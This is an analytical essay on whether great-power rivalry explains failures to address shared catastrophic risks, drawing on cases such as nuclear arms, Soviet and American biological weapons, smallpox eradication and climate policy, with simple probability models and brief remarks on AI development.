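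Hines, who had worked in the American defence community, saw similar habits there in the 1980s. He recalled that most analysts were already sure what Soviet leaders wanted and searched the evidence for signs of it. In 1976 the director of central intelligence had appointed Team B, a panel of outsiders known for taking a darker view of the Soviet threat. Its head, Richard Pipes, later argued that Soviet leaders thought the better-prepared side could win a nuclear war. The interviews contradict this. A 1968 study for the Soviet defence ministry had concluded that Moscow could not win, even if it struck first.

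But ideology doesn't predict very well who fears whom. China and the Soviet Union were both communist, but their troops fought along their border in 1969. Three years later Richard Nixon, who had built his career on anticommunism, visited Beijing to improve relations, partly to counterbalance Moscow. Rivalry over power explains both events more easily.

Ronald Reagan's change of mind is more ambiguous. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but said in Moscow five years later that he had been talking about another era. Reassurance could evidently persuade even a firm anticommunist. But Mikhail Gorbachev was also abandoning much of the ideology that Reagan feared, so his concessions may not have been enough on their own.

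Leaders' beliefs about their country can matter too. France began secret research on a bomb in December 1954, almost two years before the Suez crisis, which some scholars cite as the decisive reason for its programme. West Germany, Italy and Sweden faced a comparable Soviet threat but did not build one. Sagan concludes that French leaders wanted the bomb mainly to restore their country's rank. Charles de Gaulle told a strategist who had sent him a book on nuclear doctrine that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

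Sagan contrasts this with Ukraine, which inherited more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and had removed them all by June 1996. By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made keeping them a mark of a pariah instead of a great power. Identity was only part of the reason, because Ukraine was also under Western economic pressure and Moscow still controlled the launch codes. But the case suggests that governments can change what counts as prestigious, so presenting a threat as a danger to all humanity could succeed even while states still distrust each other.

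### Whether rivalry is the cause, a pretext or part of a cycle

Sears's theory includes domestic politics and beliefs among its conditions, so evidence for either does not refute it. Such evidence does count against the simpler claim that rivalry alone makes leaders adopt a national framing. Farago (2025) defends the security model against Sagan in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*. He accepts that domestic politics and norms matter, but argues that security concerns shape both.

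Farago's argument comes close to treating rivalry as the root cause. On that view, a foreign threat creates the agencies that warn about it and makes voters willing to listen. If rivalry is only a pretext, agencies and politicians would want the same programmes anyway and would find another enemy if they lost this one. A third possibility is that rivalry and domestic interests reinforce each other. Agencies take advantage of a real threat by exaggerating it, and the programmes they win frighten the rival, whose own agencies then benefit.

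| Evidence to look for | If rivalry is the root cause | If it is a pretext | If the causes interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private papers | Officials fear the rival as much as they say in public | They privately doubt the threat | Their fear is real but strongest where it suits their agency |
| Origin of the programme | The idea follows the rival's move | The idea and the money both come earlier | The idea comes earlier, but the money follows the rival's move |
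| End of the rivalry | Programmes shrink | Agencies name a new threat and keep them | Programmes shrink, but agencies slow the cuts |

Kent's note counts against the idea that the missile gap was merely a pretext, since he was describing real uncertainty in a secret document. The disagreement between the air force and the army fits an interaction between great-power rivalry and domestic interests, because each service leaned toward the estimate that suited it. The history of the hydrogen bomb fits too, since it was a long-standing research project that won presidential backing only after the first Soviet atomic test. Private papers are limited evidence, though, because people can sincerely come to believe what benefits their employer, and a memorandum that expresses fear does not show where the fear came from.

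Cases where an interest group acted before there was much of a threat are more revealing. South Africa's nuclear programme began in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines. Sagan accepts its scientists' account that they first wanted explosives for peaceful uses such as mining. The prime minister approved the construction of devices in 1974, a year before Cuban forces intervened in Angola. President F. W. de Klerk later cited those forces to explain why the country had needed a deterrent. The threat looks more like a later justification than the original cause, though it may have helped to turn a scientific project into an arsenal. Researchers could likewise check whether the AI companies that cite China when asking for lighter regulation wanted the same changes before China became a close competitor.

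Soviet missile production is the best evidence that domestic interests and great-power rivalry interact. American analysts assumed that Soviet generals had ordered the missiles they received, so they read the large numbers as a sign of aggressive plans. Hines thinks this led them to exaggerate the danger. Surplus missiles built to keep a factory open could therefore strengthen the American case for more weapons, even though nobody in Moscow had meant them as a threat.

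A simple calculation shows how industrial pressure and rivalry can together enlarge both arsenals. Suppose each of two countries builds 40 missiles for its basic defence, another 60 because of pressure from its own industry, and one more for every two its rival has. Both will end up with 200, since 100 + 200/2 = 200. If industry in both countries stopped pressing for its 60 missiles, each arsenal would fall by 120, to 80, because each country would also respond to the other's reduction. If the industrial pressure continued but the countries stopped reacting to each other, each arsenal would fall by 100, to 100. These two reductions add up to 220, more than the original 200, so nobody can divide the arsenal neatly into a share due to rivalry and a share due to domestic interests.

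If only one country freed itself from industrial pressure, its arsenal would fall to 120 and its rival's to 160. Domestic reform in one country could thus reduce the danger from both, if the other noticed the smaller arsenal and did not dismiss it as a trick.

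## Disbelief, distant costs and technological lock-in

Great powers that trusted each other completely might still keep a dangerous technology if their leaders doubted the danger, expected most of the harm to fall on later generations, or had stopped asking whether to keep it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, uses early doubt and delayed harm to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. It builds on Sears's work and on arguments that Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations at the University of Nottingham, has made since 2007. Lock-in means that industries, institutions and habits grow up around a technology until it is very hard to give up.

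### Disagreement while the bomb was new

The article's explanation starts with the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, a society could still change course cheaply but doesn't know enough about the harm to want to. By the time the harm is obvious, changing course is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes two requirements behind the dilemma, knowledge and control. Regulators have to know what causes a risk and what reducing it would cost, and they need the technical skill, legal authority and political support to act.

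In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. These could destroy several cities but not civilization, so people who denied that the existing arsenal threatened humanity were right. Stronger evidence that nuclear weapons could threaten humanity came from the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s and the first nuclear winter studies in 1983. By then the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, and armed services, laboratories and alliances relied on them.

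But Mian and Pelopidas (2022) argue that the people who set the world on this path understood from the beginning that it could end in catastrophe. They cite a memorandum of 25 April 1945 in which Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed Truman on the nearly completed bomb and warned that modern civilization might be completely destroyed. The memorandum shows that some people in power knew of the danger, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that leaders disagreed about how serious and urgent it was. Stimson wrote that the world would "eventually" be at the mercy of such a weapon, and a president could believe that and still think there was plenty of time.

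In the earlier stag hunt, leaders who doubted the danger needed more trust before they would show restraint. The table shows how much trust they would need if an arms race might end in a catastrophe that makes mutual arming worth nothing.

| Leader's estimate of the chance that an arms race ends in catastrophe | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% |
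| 90% | 17% |
| 100% | 0% |

Two governments that were each 90 percent sure the other would show restraint would show restraint themselves in every row. Disbelief could replace distrust as the explanation only if leaders saw so little danger that they no longer preferred mutual restraint, perhaps because they wanted the weapon for prestige.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the chance of nuclear war is *p* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

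1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

*Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2023) uses a yearly risk of 1 percent as an illustration, which gives a 63.4 percent chance of war within a century. The table shows how much that chance depends on the yearly risk.

| Yearly risk | Within 4 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
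| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

Nobody knows which row is right. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall 2022) puts the yearly risk probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. That leaves a wide range, and at its low end humanity could have thousands of years to find a solution. But even at 1 percent a year, a president has a 96 percent chance of finishing a four-year term without a nuclear war.

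The political scientist Joseph Nye pointed out that the cumulative chance of war need not approach certainty if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the risk starts at 1 percent and drops by a fifth every year, the chance of war over all future time is only about 5 percent. (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, who cite this example, give the yearly drop as 80 percent, which would make the total about 1 percent.) Sustaining a one-fifth yearly drop is demanding, because after twenty years the yearly risk would have to be roughly one in 9,000.

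Uchaev and Kvartalnov see cycles instead of a steady decline, with peaks around 1962, 1983 and 2022, and they think these prevent any firm conclusion. But cycles alone are not very reassuring, because a yearly risk that alternated between 0.2 and 1.8 percent would produce almost exactly the same chance of war within a century as a constant 1 percent.

### Who benefits and who pays

Rendall calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded" good, meaning that its benefits come early and its harms come late. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied the same term to fossil fuels. People alive today are safer if deterrence prevents conventional wars, but if it eventually fails, much of the damage may fall on people who had no say in the decision.

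Suppose each generation governs for 30 years and values the protection it gets from nuclear weapons at 30. A nuclear war would cause a loss of 100 for that generation and another 900 for later generations. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the generation in power has a 26 percent chance of suffering a war. Its own expected loss is therefore 26, which is less than 30, so keeping the weapons looks worthwhile. If it also counted the losses of later generations, the expected loss would be 260. If no war occurs, the next generation faces the same figures and makes the same choice.

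Rendall argues in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* that perpetuating deterrence is foolish if it doesn't reduce the risk of war. If it does, the living gain "a better chance of dying in bed" while leaving later generations to rebuild after a war.

The benefit of 30 in this example comes mostly from fear of a rival. If the great powers trusted each other, nuclear weapons would protect them from much less. Even a selfish generation would do better to give the weapons up if the benefit fell to 20. Delayed costs therefore help explain why governments let fear of a rival outweigh a much larger danger, but only in combination with that fear.

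Fossil fuels are different, because cheap energy is useful even to a country with friendly neighbours. Since the harm from burning them is delayed, countries could keep warming the climate without any rivalry. The 2026 article applies the same reasoning to climate engineering. Governments might spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet while they kept burning fossil fuels. If a war or a pandemic later stopped the spraying, temperatures could soar, but in any one year this might seem too unlikely to worry about.

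The article is more tentative about AI. Many people expect the danger from superintelligent AI to pass once developers have aligned it. But if alignment takes a long time, or doesn't last, each new advance could bring large profits and only a small added risk, so companies might always be tempted to take one more step.

### What people told pollsters

Surveys suggest that the American public did believe in the danger. In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske combined Americans' estimates of the chance of a nuclear war with their estimates of the chance of dying in one, which implied about a one-in-three chance of being killed in a nuclear attack. In a 1984 survey, 86 percent of Americans were unsure whether life on earth would survive a nuclear war. Yet few Americans in the 1980s called nuclear war one of the country's most important problems, except during a few years in the middle of the decade.

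Rendall brings together several surveys with the same pattern.

| Group | What they believed | What they gave priority to |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the University of New Hampshire, 1980s | 44% put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at half or more; 88% did not expect, or want, to survive | Over 50% were involved in other social and political causes, 12% in issues directly related to the nuclear arms race |
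| Americans | In 2018, they put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lives at almost 50% | In mid-2022, during the war in Ukraine, they named inflation as the top problem |
| Russians | In 2015–2018, 75 to 80% said a nuclear war with NATO would cause human extinction | In 2022, social media posts showed most concern about inflation and empty shelves |

In the 1980s the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the country's most important problem. The most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were problems "here and now". That answer is compatible with Fiske's figure. A yearly risk of 1 percent amounts to about 33 percent over 40 years, so people could expect a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in the rest of their lives and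 still be 99 percent sure of avoiding it this year. The answer is harder to reconcile with the views of the large minorities of Americans who thought nuclear war likely within ten years.

These answers also weaken the idea that a generation knowingly leaves the harm to its descendants, since a one-in-three chance of dying is a very large risk to take oneself. Procrastination and helplessness fit the answers better, and Rendall doesn't claim that most people are gambling on purpose. People tend to worry less about disasters they haven't experienced, and they are poor at comparing very large losses. In one experiment, participants judged a war that killed eight times as many people as another to be only twice as bad.

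Part of the helplessness comes from distrust. Americans and Russians both told pollsters they would like all countries to disarm but doubted it was feasible, largely because they thought other countries would prevent it. Americans who saw a greater threat of nuclear attack were more in favour of keeping nuclear weapons. For them, as for Strauss in 1949, fear of the danger strengthened the case for being armed against a rival.

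The surveys may overstate worry, because a pollster's question can itself arouse it. In research by Benoît Pelopidas, 80 percent of Europeans agreed at least partly that the prospect of nuclear war frightened them, but 39 percent also agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about it. The surveys also didn't measure the beliefs of the few officials who have usually controlled nuclear policy.

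### States that assume unlimited time

Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace the neglect to an assumption they think is built into the modern state, that history will go on indefinitely. Medieval Christian rulers expected the world to end and used that expectation to justify empires that would unite believers beforehand. But as the sovereign state developed, governments in absolutist France and early modern England banned apocalyptic prophecies. If humanity has no common fate to prepare for, each state can reasonably look after itself and ask its citizens to die for it. Nuclear weapons contradict this view of history because they could end human history.

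They derive two predictions from this contradiction. People who take the possible end of humanity seriously will try to limit state sovereignty. Governments that keep their sovereignty will instead "eternalize" nuclear weapons, that is, find ways to see them as compatible with an endless future.

Eternalizing can take several forms. The strategist Herman Kahn argued that a country could survive a nuclear war and recover. Ronald Reagan hoped that a missile shield would remove the threat. In 2018 Vladimir Putin said that Russians killed in a nuclear war would go to paradise as martyrs, while the aggressors would simply die. Uchaev and Kvartalnov acknowledge that Putin was restating ordinary deterrence, but they think such language makes a suicidal threat seem less absurd. In their later study, they report a similar tendency in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

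The evidence only partly supports their first prediction. In their 1955 warning about the end of the human race, Russell and Einstein wrote that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". By contrast, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promoted the 2017 treaty banning them, stresses humanitarian harm and does not challenge the system of sovereign states. But Malenkov spoke in 1954 of the end of world civilization without proposing any authority above the Soviet Union. Reagan also fits poorly as an example of eternalizing, since he wanted a missile shield partly because he took the danger of nuclear war seriously.

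A larger difficulty is that an assumption shared by all sovereign states cannot explain why they act on some dangers and not others. Sovereign states took part in all ten of Sears's episodes, four of which ended in at least partial consensus. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1987, the year Uchaev and Kvartalnov's climate case begins. The historical link between empire and the end of the world is not universal either. Uchaev and Kvartalnov note that ancient Egypt, China and pre-Christian Rome built empires without expecting history to end.

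Their theory is more useful for explaining why officials start from a national framing, even when relations with other states are good. It cannot predict when officials will abandon that framing, which seems to depend more on what they would have to give up to act and how much they trust the other side.

### When governments stop asking

Lock-in also affects whether governments consider giving up a weapon at all. In *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, Walker (2020) observes that several states have abandoned nuclear programmes before finishing them, but no fully fledged nuclear weapon state has given up its arsenal. He calls the weapons "embedded" once a country has factories and bases for them, military plans that depend on them, and a public story that justifies them. Embedding also involves national identity, acceptance by other states, and security dilemmas with rivals. Distrust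 therefore helps keep the weapons in place, but the other five factors would remain even if a country stopped fearing its rival.

South Africa, which dismantled its bombs, is the obvious exception. Walker replies that it had never turned them into usable military weapons and did not show the signs of embeddedness. This distinction is fair as long as researchers look for those signs before they know what a state decided. Otherwise they could classify any country that disarmed as never having been fully fledged, and no case could count against the rule.

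The political scientist Jacques Hymans uses the same word more narrowly, for a state's persistent failure to reconsider whether to have nuclear weapons. He argues that this failure comes partly from a habit of speaking and thinking of the bomb as a god, which puts it beyond any calculation of costs and benefits. He looks for this metaphor in the history of nuclear policy in India, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. He also studies three senior officials, one each from the United States, Britain and France, who eventually turned against the bomb.

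If Hymans is right, better relations with a rival would not be enough, because officials would still never ask whether they needed the weapons. But the metaphor may result from possessing the weapons rather than cause it, since people can come to revere what they already depend on. Some governments have also asked the question openly. In 2016 the British House of Commons debated whether to replace the country's nuclear missile submarines and voted to do so by 472 to 117. Habit had not prevented the debate, but distrust influenced the vote, since many members cited an uncertain world and a hostile Russia.

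Pelopidas argues in *The Birth of Nuclear Eternity* that people have not always regarded nuclear weapons as permanent, and that the range of political futures they considered possible shrank in the 1960s. International control had already failed by then, so the belief that the weapons are permanent cannot explain why governments built them. It may help explain why governments kept them when relations improved.

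The end of the Cold War is the closest thing to a test. Distrust between Moscow and Washington fell sharply, yet neither came close to giving up its nuclear arsenal. Rendall thinks that Mikhail Gorbachev's overtures created a chance for radical change and that Western governments put less effort into building the peace than they had put into winning the Cold War. NATO expanded toward Russia instead of reciprocating. However, the countries that joined NATO wanted protection in case Russia became dangerous again, so some distrust remained. Better relations also made nuclear war seem less likely, which removed much of the pressure to use the opportunity.

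## Whether the cases were selected to fit and whether rivalry was needed

Moscow and Washington kept their nuclear arsenals through the 1990s, when they distrusted each other less than at any time since the 1940s. Critics can say this refutes the claim that rivalry makes great powers neglect shared dangers, though someone who holds that view can treat it as an exception. The two sides disagree partly about how the cases were selected. A scholar who expects rivalry to cause failure may choose cases that fit, or describe doubtful ones so that they seem to fit.

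The other part is about overdetermination, which occurs when several causes are present and each would have been enough to produce the outcome. A plane with neither fuel nor a pilot still can't take off once someone finds a pilot. Likewise, rivalry may have been present at every failure even though removing it would not have changed any of them. A longer and fairer list of cases would help with the first problem but do little about this one.

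### Choosing and coding the episodes

Sears counted at least partial consensus in four of his ten episodes and studied one of those four in depth, so the complaint that he collected only failures is wrong. But he looked at dangers for which somebody had appealed on humanity's behalf, which leaves out dangers that governments dealt with quietly and dangers nobody noticed. Failure would look rarer if the quiet successes were included and more common if the unnoticed dangers were.

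Lists of treaties are also biased, since states sign arms control agreements because they are rivals. Allies such as Britain and the United States have never needed a treaty to protect themselves from each other's missiles. *Comparing the Cold War Nuclear Crisis and the Climate Crisis* (Attridge, 2024) finds that national security was the most important driver of nuclear cooperation among the five permanent members of the Security Council. Treaties between enemies are therefore weaker counterexamples than they seem, since the rivalry created much of the danger that the treaties reduced.

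The table below adds several cases to Sears's ten. Rivalry counts as high if at least two great powers were preparing their forces mainly against each other. Action counts as adequate if the particular danger governments set out to reduce became much smaller and stayed that way. An asterisk marks a doubtful placement.

| | Adequate action | Inadequate action |
|---|---|---|
| High rivalry | Smallpox (1967–1980); spread of nuclear weapons (1968)*; American biological weapons (1969); ozone hole (1987)* | International control of atomic energy (1946); Soviet biological weapons (1971–1992); nuclear winter (1980s)*; prohibition of nuclear weapons (2017); climate emergency (recent years); artificial intelligence (so far)* |
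| Low rivalry | Chemical weapons (1993)* | Nuclear disarmament (1990s)*; global warming (1990s); biodiversity loss (since 1992)*; inspections for biological weapons (2001) |

As the cases are classified, governments failed in six of the ten with high rivalry and four of the five with low rivalry, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But seven of the fifteen classifications are doubtful, and changing two of them would be enough to reverse the result.

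Two of the cases, the spread of nuclear weapons and the ozone agreement, could be classified differently. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and nine have it today, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 looks like a success. But the treaty also committed its members to negotiate on disarmament, and Dalaqua (2011), in *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, a thesis on the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, judged that none of the five recognized nuclear powers had this commitment on its agenda. Governments signed the ozone agreement in September 1987, less than three months before Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, so the rivalry was arguably already fading. If the first case is reclassified as "inadequate" and the second as "low rivalry", the failure rates become 78 percent with high rivalry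 and 67 percent with low.

The other doubtful cases are also hard to judge. Sears counts nuclear winter as a success, but the largest cuts in nuclear warheads came as the Cold War ended and may have had little to do with warnings about nuclear winter. Stockpiles fell by tens of thousands of warheads in the 1990s, but tens of thousands remained. Most countries have destroyed their declared chemical weapons, yet Syria used some after joining the treaty, and such weapons never threatened the whole species. Biodiversity loss has continued under both low and high rivalry, and the AI case isn't over.

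Biological weapons appear twice because the two superpowers behaved differently, whereas Sears treats them as one success. Even a scholar with no theory to defend could have coded that episode differently depending on the year they judged it. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, most arms control experts believed after the 1972 convention that biological warfare "had been removed from the scene". Doubts grew after 1979, when an anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Washington publicly questioned whether Moscow was keeping to the treaty, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a Soviet laboratory director defected in 1989.

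All four of Sears's successes date from the Cold War. This counts against the simple claim that more rivalry means more failure. It fits better with Sears's own theory, in which a stable distribution of power favours consensus, because the superpowers were fairly evenly matched by the late 1960s. To keep judgements about the rivalry independent of the outcome, one group of researchers could code the state of the rivalry from documents written before each decision, and a second group, who had not seen the first group's work, could code the outcomes.

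### Agreement between enemies

Smallpox is the clearest case of enemies removing a common danger. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958 and later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while an American, Donald Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's campaign. The last natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977, when the country was at war with Ethiopia, which Moscow was arming. Smallpox could not have ended humanity, but it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

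Rivalry didn't get in the way of smallpox eradication because neither government had to give up anything it valued in competing with the other. The whole campaign cost about $300 million, and the Soviet Union kept the virus. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that Soviet scientists had already turned smallpox into a weapon by the early 1970s, while their country was helping to eradicate the disease.

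The great powers also gave up little in the other two agreements. Moscow wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep the bomb away from West Germany, and the ozone negotiators let the Soviet Union finish factories already in its five-year plan. These cases show that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger. But they are weak evidence of what rivals do when the remedy would require one of them to give up a weapon it thinks it needs, so the biological weapons case matters more.

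### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that the American programme had just "reached fruition" after 25 years, so failure alone doesn't explain his decision. Yet Zilinskas cites the explanation that the weapons "lacked military usefulness". Both can be true, since a working weapon may add little for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that America would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that poorer countries were learning from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

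Nixon also said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". This concern for humanity supported the same decision as the national calculation, so we can't separate their influence in this case.

Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons does show restraint without trust, because he acted alone and did not wait for Moscow to follow. In the stag hunt described earlier, a government needs confidence in its rival only when being the only unarmed side would be dangerous. If germ weapons added almost nothing to American security, giving them up was the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did, and we can learn little from the decision about how distrust affects harder choices.

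The treaty that followed also required little of the superpowers. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone. Moscow opposed it at first, then changed its position in 1971. When the two superpowers settled the final text, they dropped the British provisions for on-site verification and for a ban on research. The 1946 talks had failed after the powers quarrelled over inspection. This time they avoided that dispute by leaving inspection out, and they signed the treaty on 10 April 1972.

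### Why Moscow built more of them

At the end of 1971, months before the signing, the Soviet Central Committee approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that could together start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

Rivalry gave the Soviet Union several motives. Its General Staff thought that the military balance favoured the United States. It also feared China after the border fighting of 1969, and many of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China as the likely target. The range of Soviet bombers supports their account, because bombers carrying germ weapons could reach China and Europe but not the American mainland, apart from Alaska. Anyone who codes this case only by Soviet-American relations, which were then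 moving toward détente, will underestimate the rivalry.

Distrust of Nixon's announcement is harder to assess, though Zilinskas considers it an important factor. Soviet officials who toured former American germ weapons buildings in August 1972 complained that the visit was superficial, and the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still working on such weapons. But the tour came after the Central Committee's decision, and the KGB was briefing people who already worked in the programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the Americans had stopped.

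After November 1969 the FBI and the US Army, without the knowledge of the rest of the government, used a double agent to tell Moscow that America was secretly continuing its offensive biological weapons programme. If distrust drove the Soviet decision, this message should have mattered a great deal. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that it had no effect. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, though they could easily have omitted a message that was fifteen years old.

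Other causes were domestic. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically ambitious chemist, saw that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. He urged the leadership to apply genetic engineering to weapons. He supposedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. Ovchinnikov's military ally, General Yefim Smirnov, needed a reason to keep his directorate going because colleagues thought germ weapons were pointless in a nuclear age.

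Zilinskas ends with six factors behind the decision. They depend on rivalry to very different degrees.

| Factor | Would it have existed without a great-power rival? |
|---|---|
| A germ weapons programme dating from 1928 | Probably; Leitenberg notes that no other country had one then |
| A civilian biotechnology industry that could serve as cover | Yes |
| Biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering | Yes, but they needed an American threat to point to |
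| Armed forces eager to match Western technology | No |
| The General Staff's fear of China and the United States | No |
| A good chance of keeping the work secret | Yes |

The expansion had six causes, but it was overdetermined only if at least two of them, say Ovchinnikov's lobbying and the General Staff's fears, would each have been enough alone. Neither a cover industry nor secrecy is enough to produce weapons. If the biologists could win money only by pointing to the Americans, then rivalry was necessary to the expansion even though it was not the biologists' motive. Nobody outside Russia can settle whether the lobbying and the fears would each have been enough, because the records of the decision are still secret and the people who talked to Leitenberg and Zilinskas did not have the clearance to know.

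The programme's persistence is better evidence that it could survive on domestic support. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to shut it down. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and promised access to the military laboratories, but the generals who had run it kept their posts. Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, years after the Cold War was over.

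### Failure without much rivalry

The experience of the 1990s suggests that easing a rivalry is not enough to free great powers to deal with shared dangers. Governments agreed to ban chemical weapons, and American money helped dismantle Soviet missiles and convert many of the civilian germ weapons laboratories to peaceful work, but the larger dangers remained.

Nuclear disarmament was "largely ignored" in the 1990s, according to Dalaqua, and the movement for it lost much of its ability to mobilize people. Campaigners still drafted a model treaty in the middle of the decade, but disarmament returned to mainstream debate only in 2007, when relations between Russia and the West were getting worse. People seem to listen to warnings about nuclear war mainly when the great powers are hostile. A list of cases built from such warnings could therefore mislead, because most of the cases will involve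 rivalry whatever the cause of failure is.

Lewis-Jones instead attributes the neglect to the liberal international order putting its own priorities and the upkeep of the existing nuclear order ahead of the danger. A country without a serious rival may feel little need to change an arrangement that suits it. On this view, American dominance could have caused the same failure that rivalry had caused earlier. The early doubts and delayed costs described in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* could also have caused it.

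On the climate, Attridge blames economic self-interest. Governments whose economies depended on fossil fuels resisted cutting emissions, whereas the cost of nuclear arsenals never had much influence on decisions during the Cold War. France, the most useful example, was uncooperative over nuclear weapons but became cooperative over the climate, where its nuclear power stations made cuts relatively cheap. China found it easy to support the Kyoto Protocol, which didn't require it to cut emissions.

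Attridge's comparison across countries can't separate the effect of fossil fuels from that of rivalry, because the two go together. The three least cooperative governments on climate, those of China, Russia and the United States, are also the three main rivals. The change over time is more helpful, because the United States was already resisting climate cooperation in the 1990s, when rivalry was low. This favours the economic explanation.

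Talks on adding inspections to the biological weapons treaty collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would put defence and business secrets at risk. The concern about secrets framed the issue in national terms, but no great-power rival was central to it. Dando and Whitby (2025) cite later reflections by the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, which suggest that a complicated situation inside the US administration also contributed to the failure.

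A defender of the claim could fairly answer that some distrust survived the Cold War, and that ten years is not long to undo forty years of rivalry. These cases show that great powers can fail without intense rivalry, but rivalry may still have done harm in 1946.

### Why more failures would prove little

Suppose that the rivalry theory gives any attempt to protect humanity an 80 percent chance of failing, and that the competing explanations, taken together, give it 70 percent. Each failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the rivalry theory by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Five independent failures multiply them by

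(0.8/0.7)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.95.

Someone who began undecided would be only 66 percent confident in the theory after all five failures. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 23 failures, and history doesn't contain that many independent cases. Several of Sears's episodes share a hazard, so his six failures amount to fewer than six independent cases.

Under the same assumptions, each success lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. Six failures and four successes would together reduce the odds to 0.44 of what they were.

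That calculation is unfair to Sears in one respect, because in his theory the chance of failure depends on the level of rivalry. Suppose instead that the chance is 90 percent under high rivalry and 40 percent under low rivalry if his theory is right, and 70 percent at either level if a competing theory is right.

| Case | Chance if the rivalry theory is right | Chance if its competitors are right | Odds for the theory multiplied by |
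|---|---|---|---|
| High rivalry, failure | 90% | 70% | 1.29 |
| High rivalry, success | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Low rivalry, failure | 40% | 70% | 0.57 |
| Low rivalry, success | 60% | 30% | 2.00 |

The familiar cases of rivals failing to agree are the least informative kind. One success amid rivalry would offset the evidence from more than four of them, so it matters a great deal whether the Biological Weapons Convention succeeded and whether governments did too little about nuclear weapons in the 1990s.

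### Records that would do better

A record of how leaders reached a decision can be stronger evidence than another case. The most useful record would show that a leader privately accepted the danger to humanity, had a proposal he thought would reduce it, and rejected the proposal because of the rival. If such a record is five times as likely to exist when the rivalry theory is right as when it is wrong, finding one shifts the odds as much as about twelve more failures would.

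The factor of five may be too high, since an official protecting a budget might write the same memorandum. If the record were only twice as likely under the rivalry theory, it would count for as much as about five failures. Private papers written before the decision deserve more weight than speeches, and papers in which the argument about the rival goes against the writer's interests deserve the most. For example, it would be very good evidence if a weapons laboratory director who wanted a ban advised against it for fear that Moscow would cheat.

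Few of the known records meet all of these conditions. Truman's papers do not, because he was only half persuaded of the need for international control. The relevant papers on the Soviet germ weapons decision date from around 1971 and include a memorandum that Ovchinnikov reportedly sent to the Central Committee. The rivalry theory would be stronger if Soviet leaders worried among themselves about American cheating, and weaker if they mostly discussed how to rescue Soviet biology.

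Researchers should also look for records that don't mention the rival. If a cabinet discussed a climate treaty for hours and talked only about coal miners and petrol prices, it would be hard to explain its decision by rivalry, however hostile relations were at the time.

### The reply that it is only a tendency

Defenders can reply to critics that no one proposed a strict law linking rivalry to failure. Rivalry may make failure more likely without making it certain, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. Neither smallpox nor Kyoto is a counterexample to that weaker claim.

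The reply is reasonable, but doctors could establish the tendency in smokers because they had thousands of patients. If governments failed 80 percent of the time when rivalry was high and 60 percent when it was low, which would be a large effect, researchers would need about 80 independent cases of each kind to have a good chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standards. The table above has ten of one kind and five of the other. Counting cases can't show that the claim is wrong if every exception is compatible with a tendency and there will never be enough cases to measure it.

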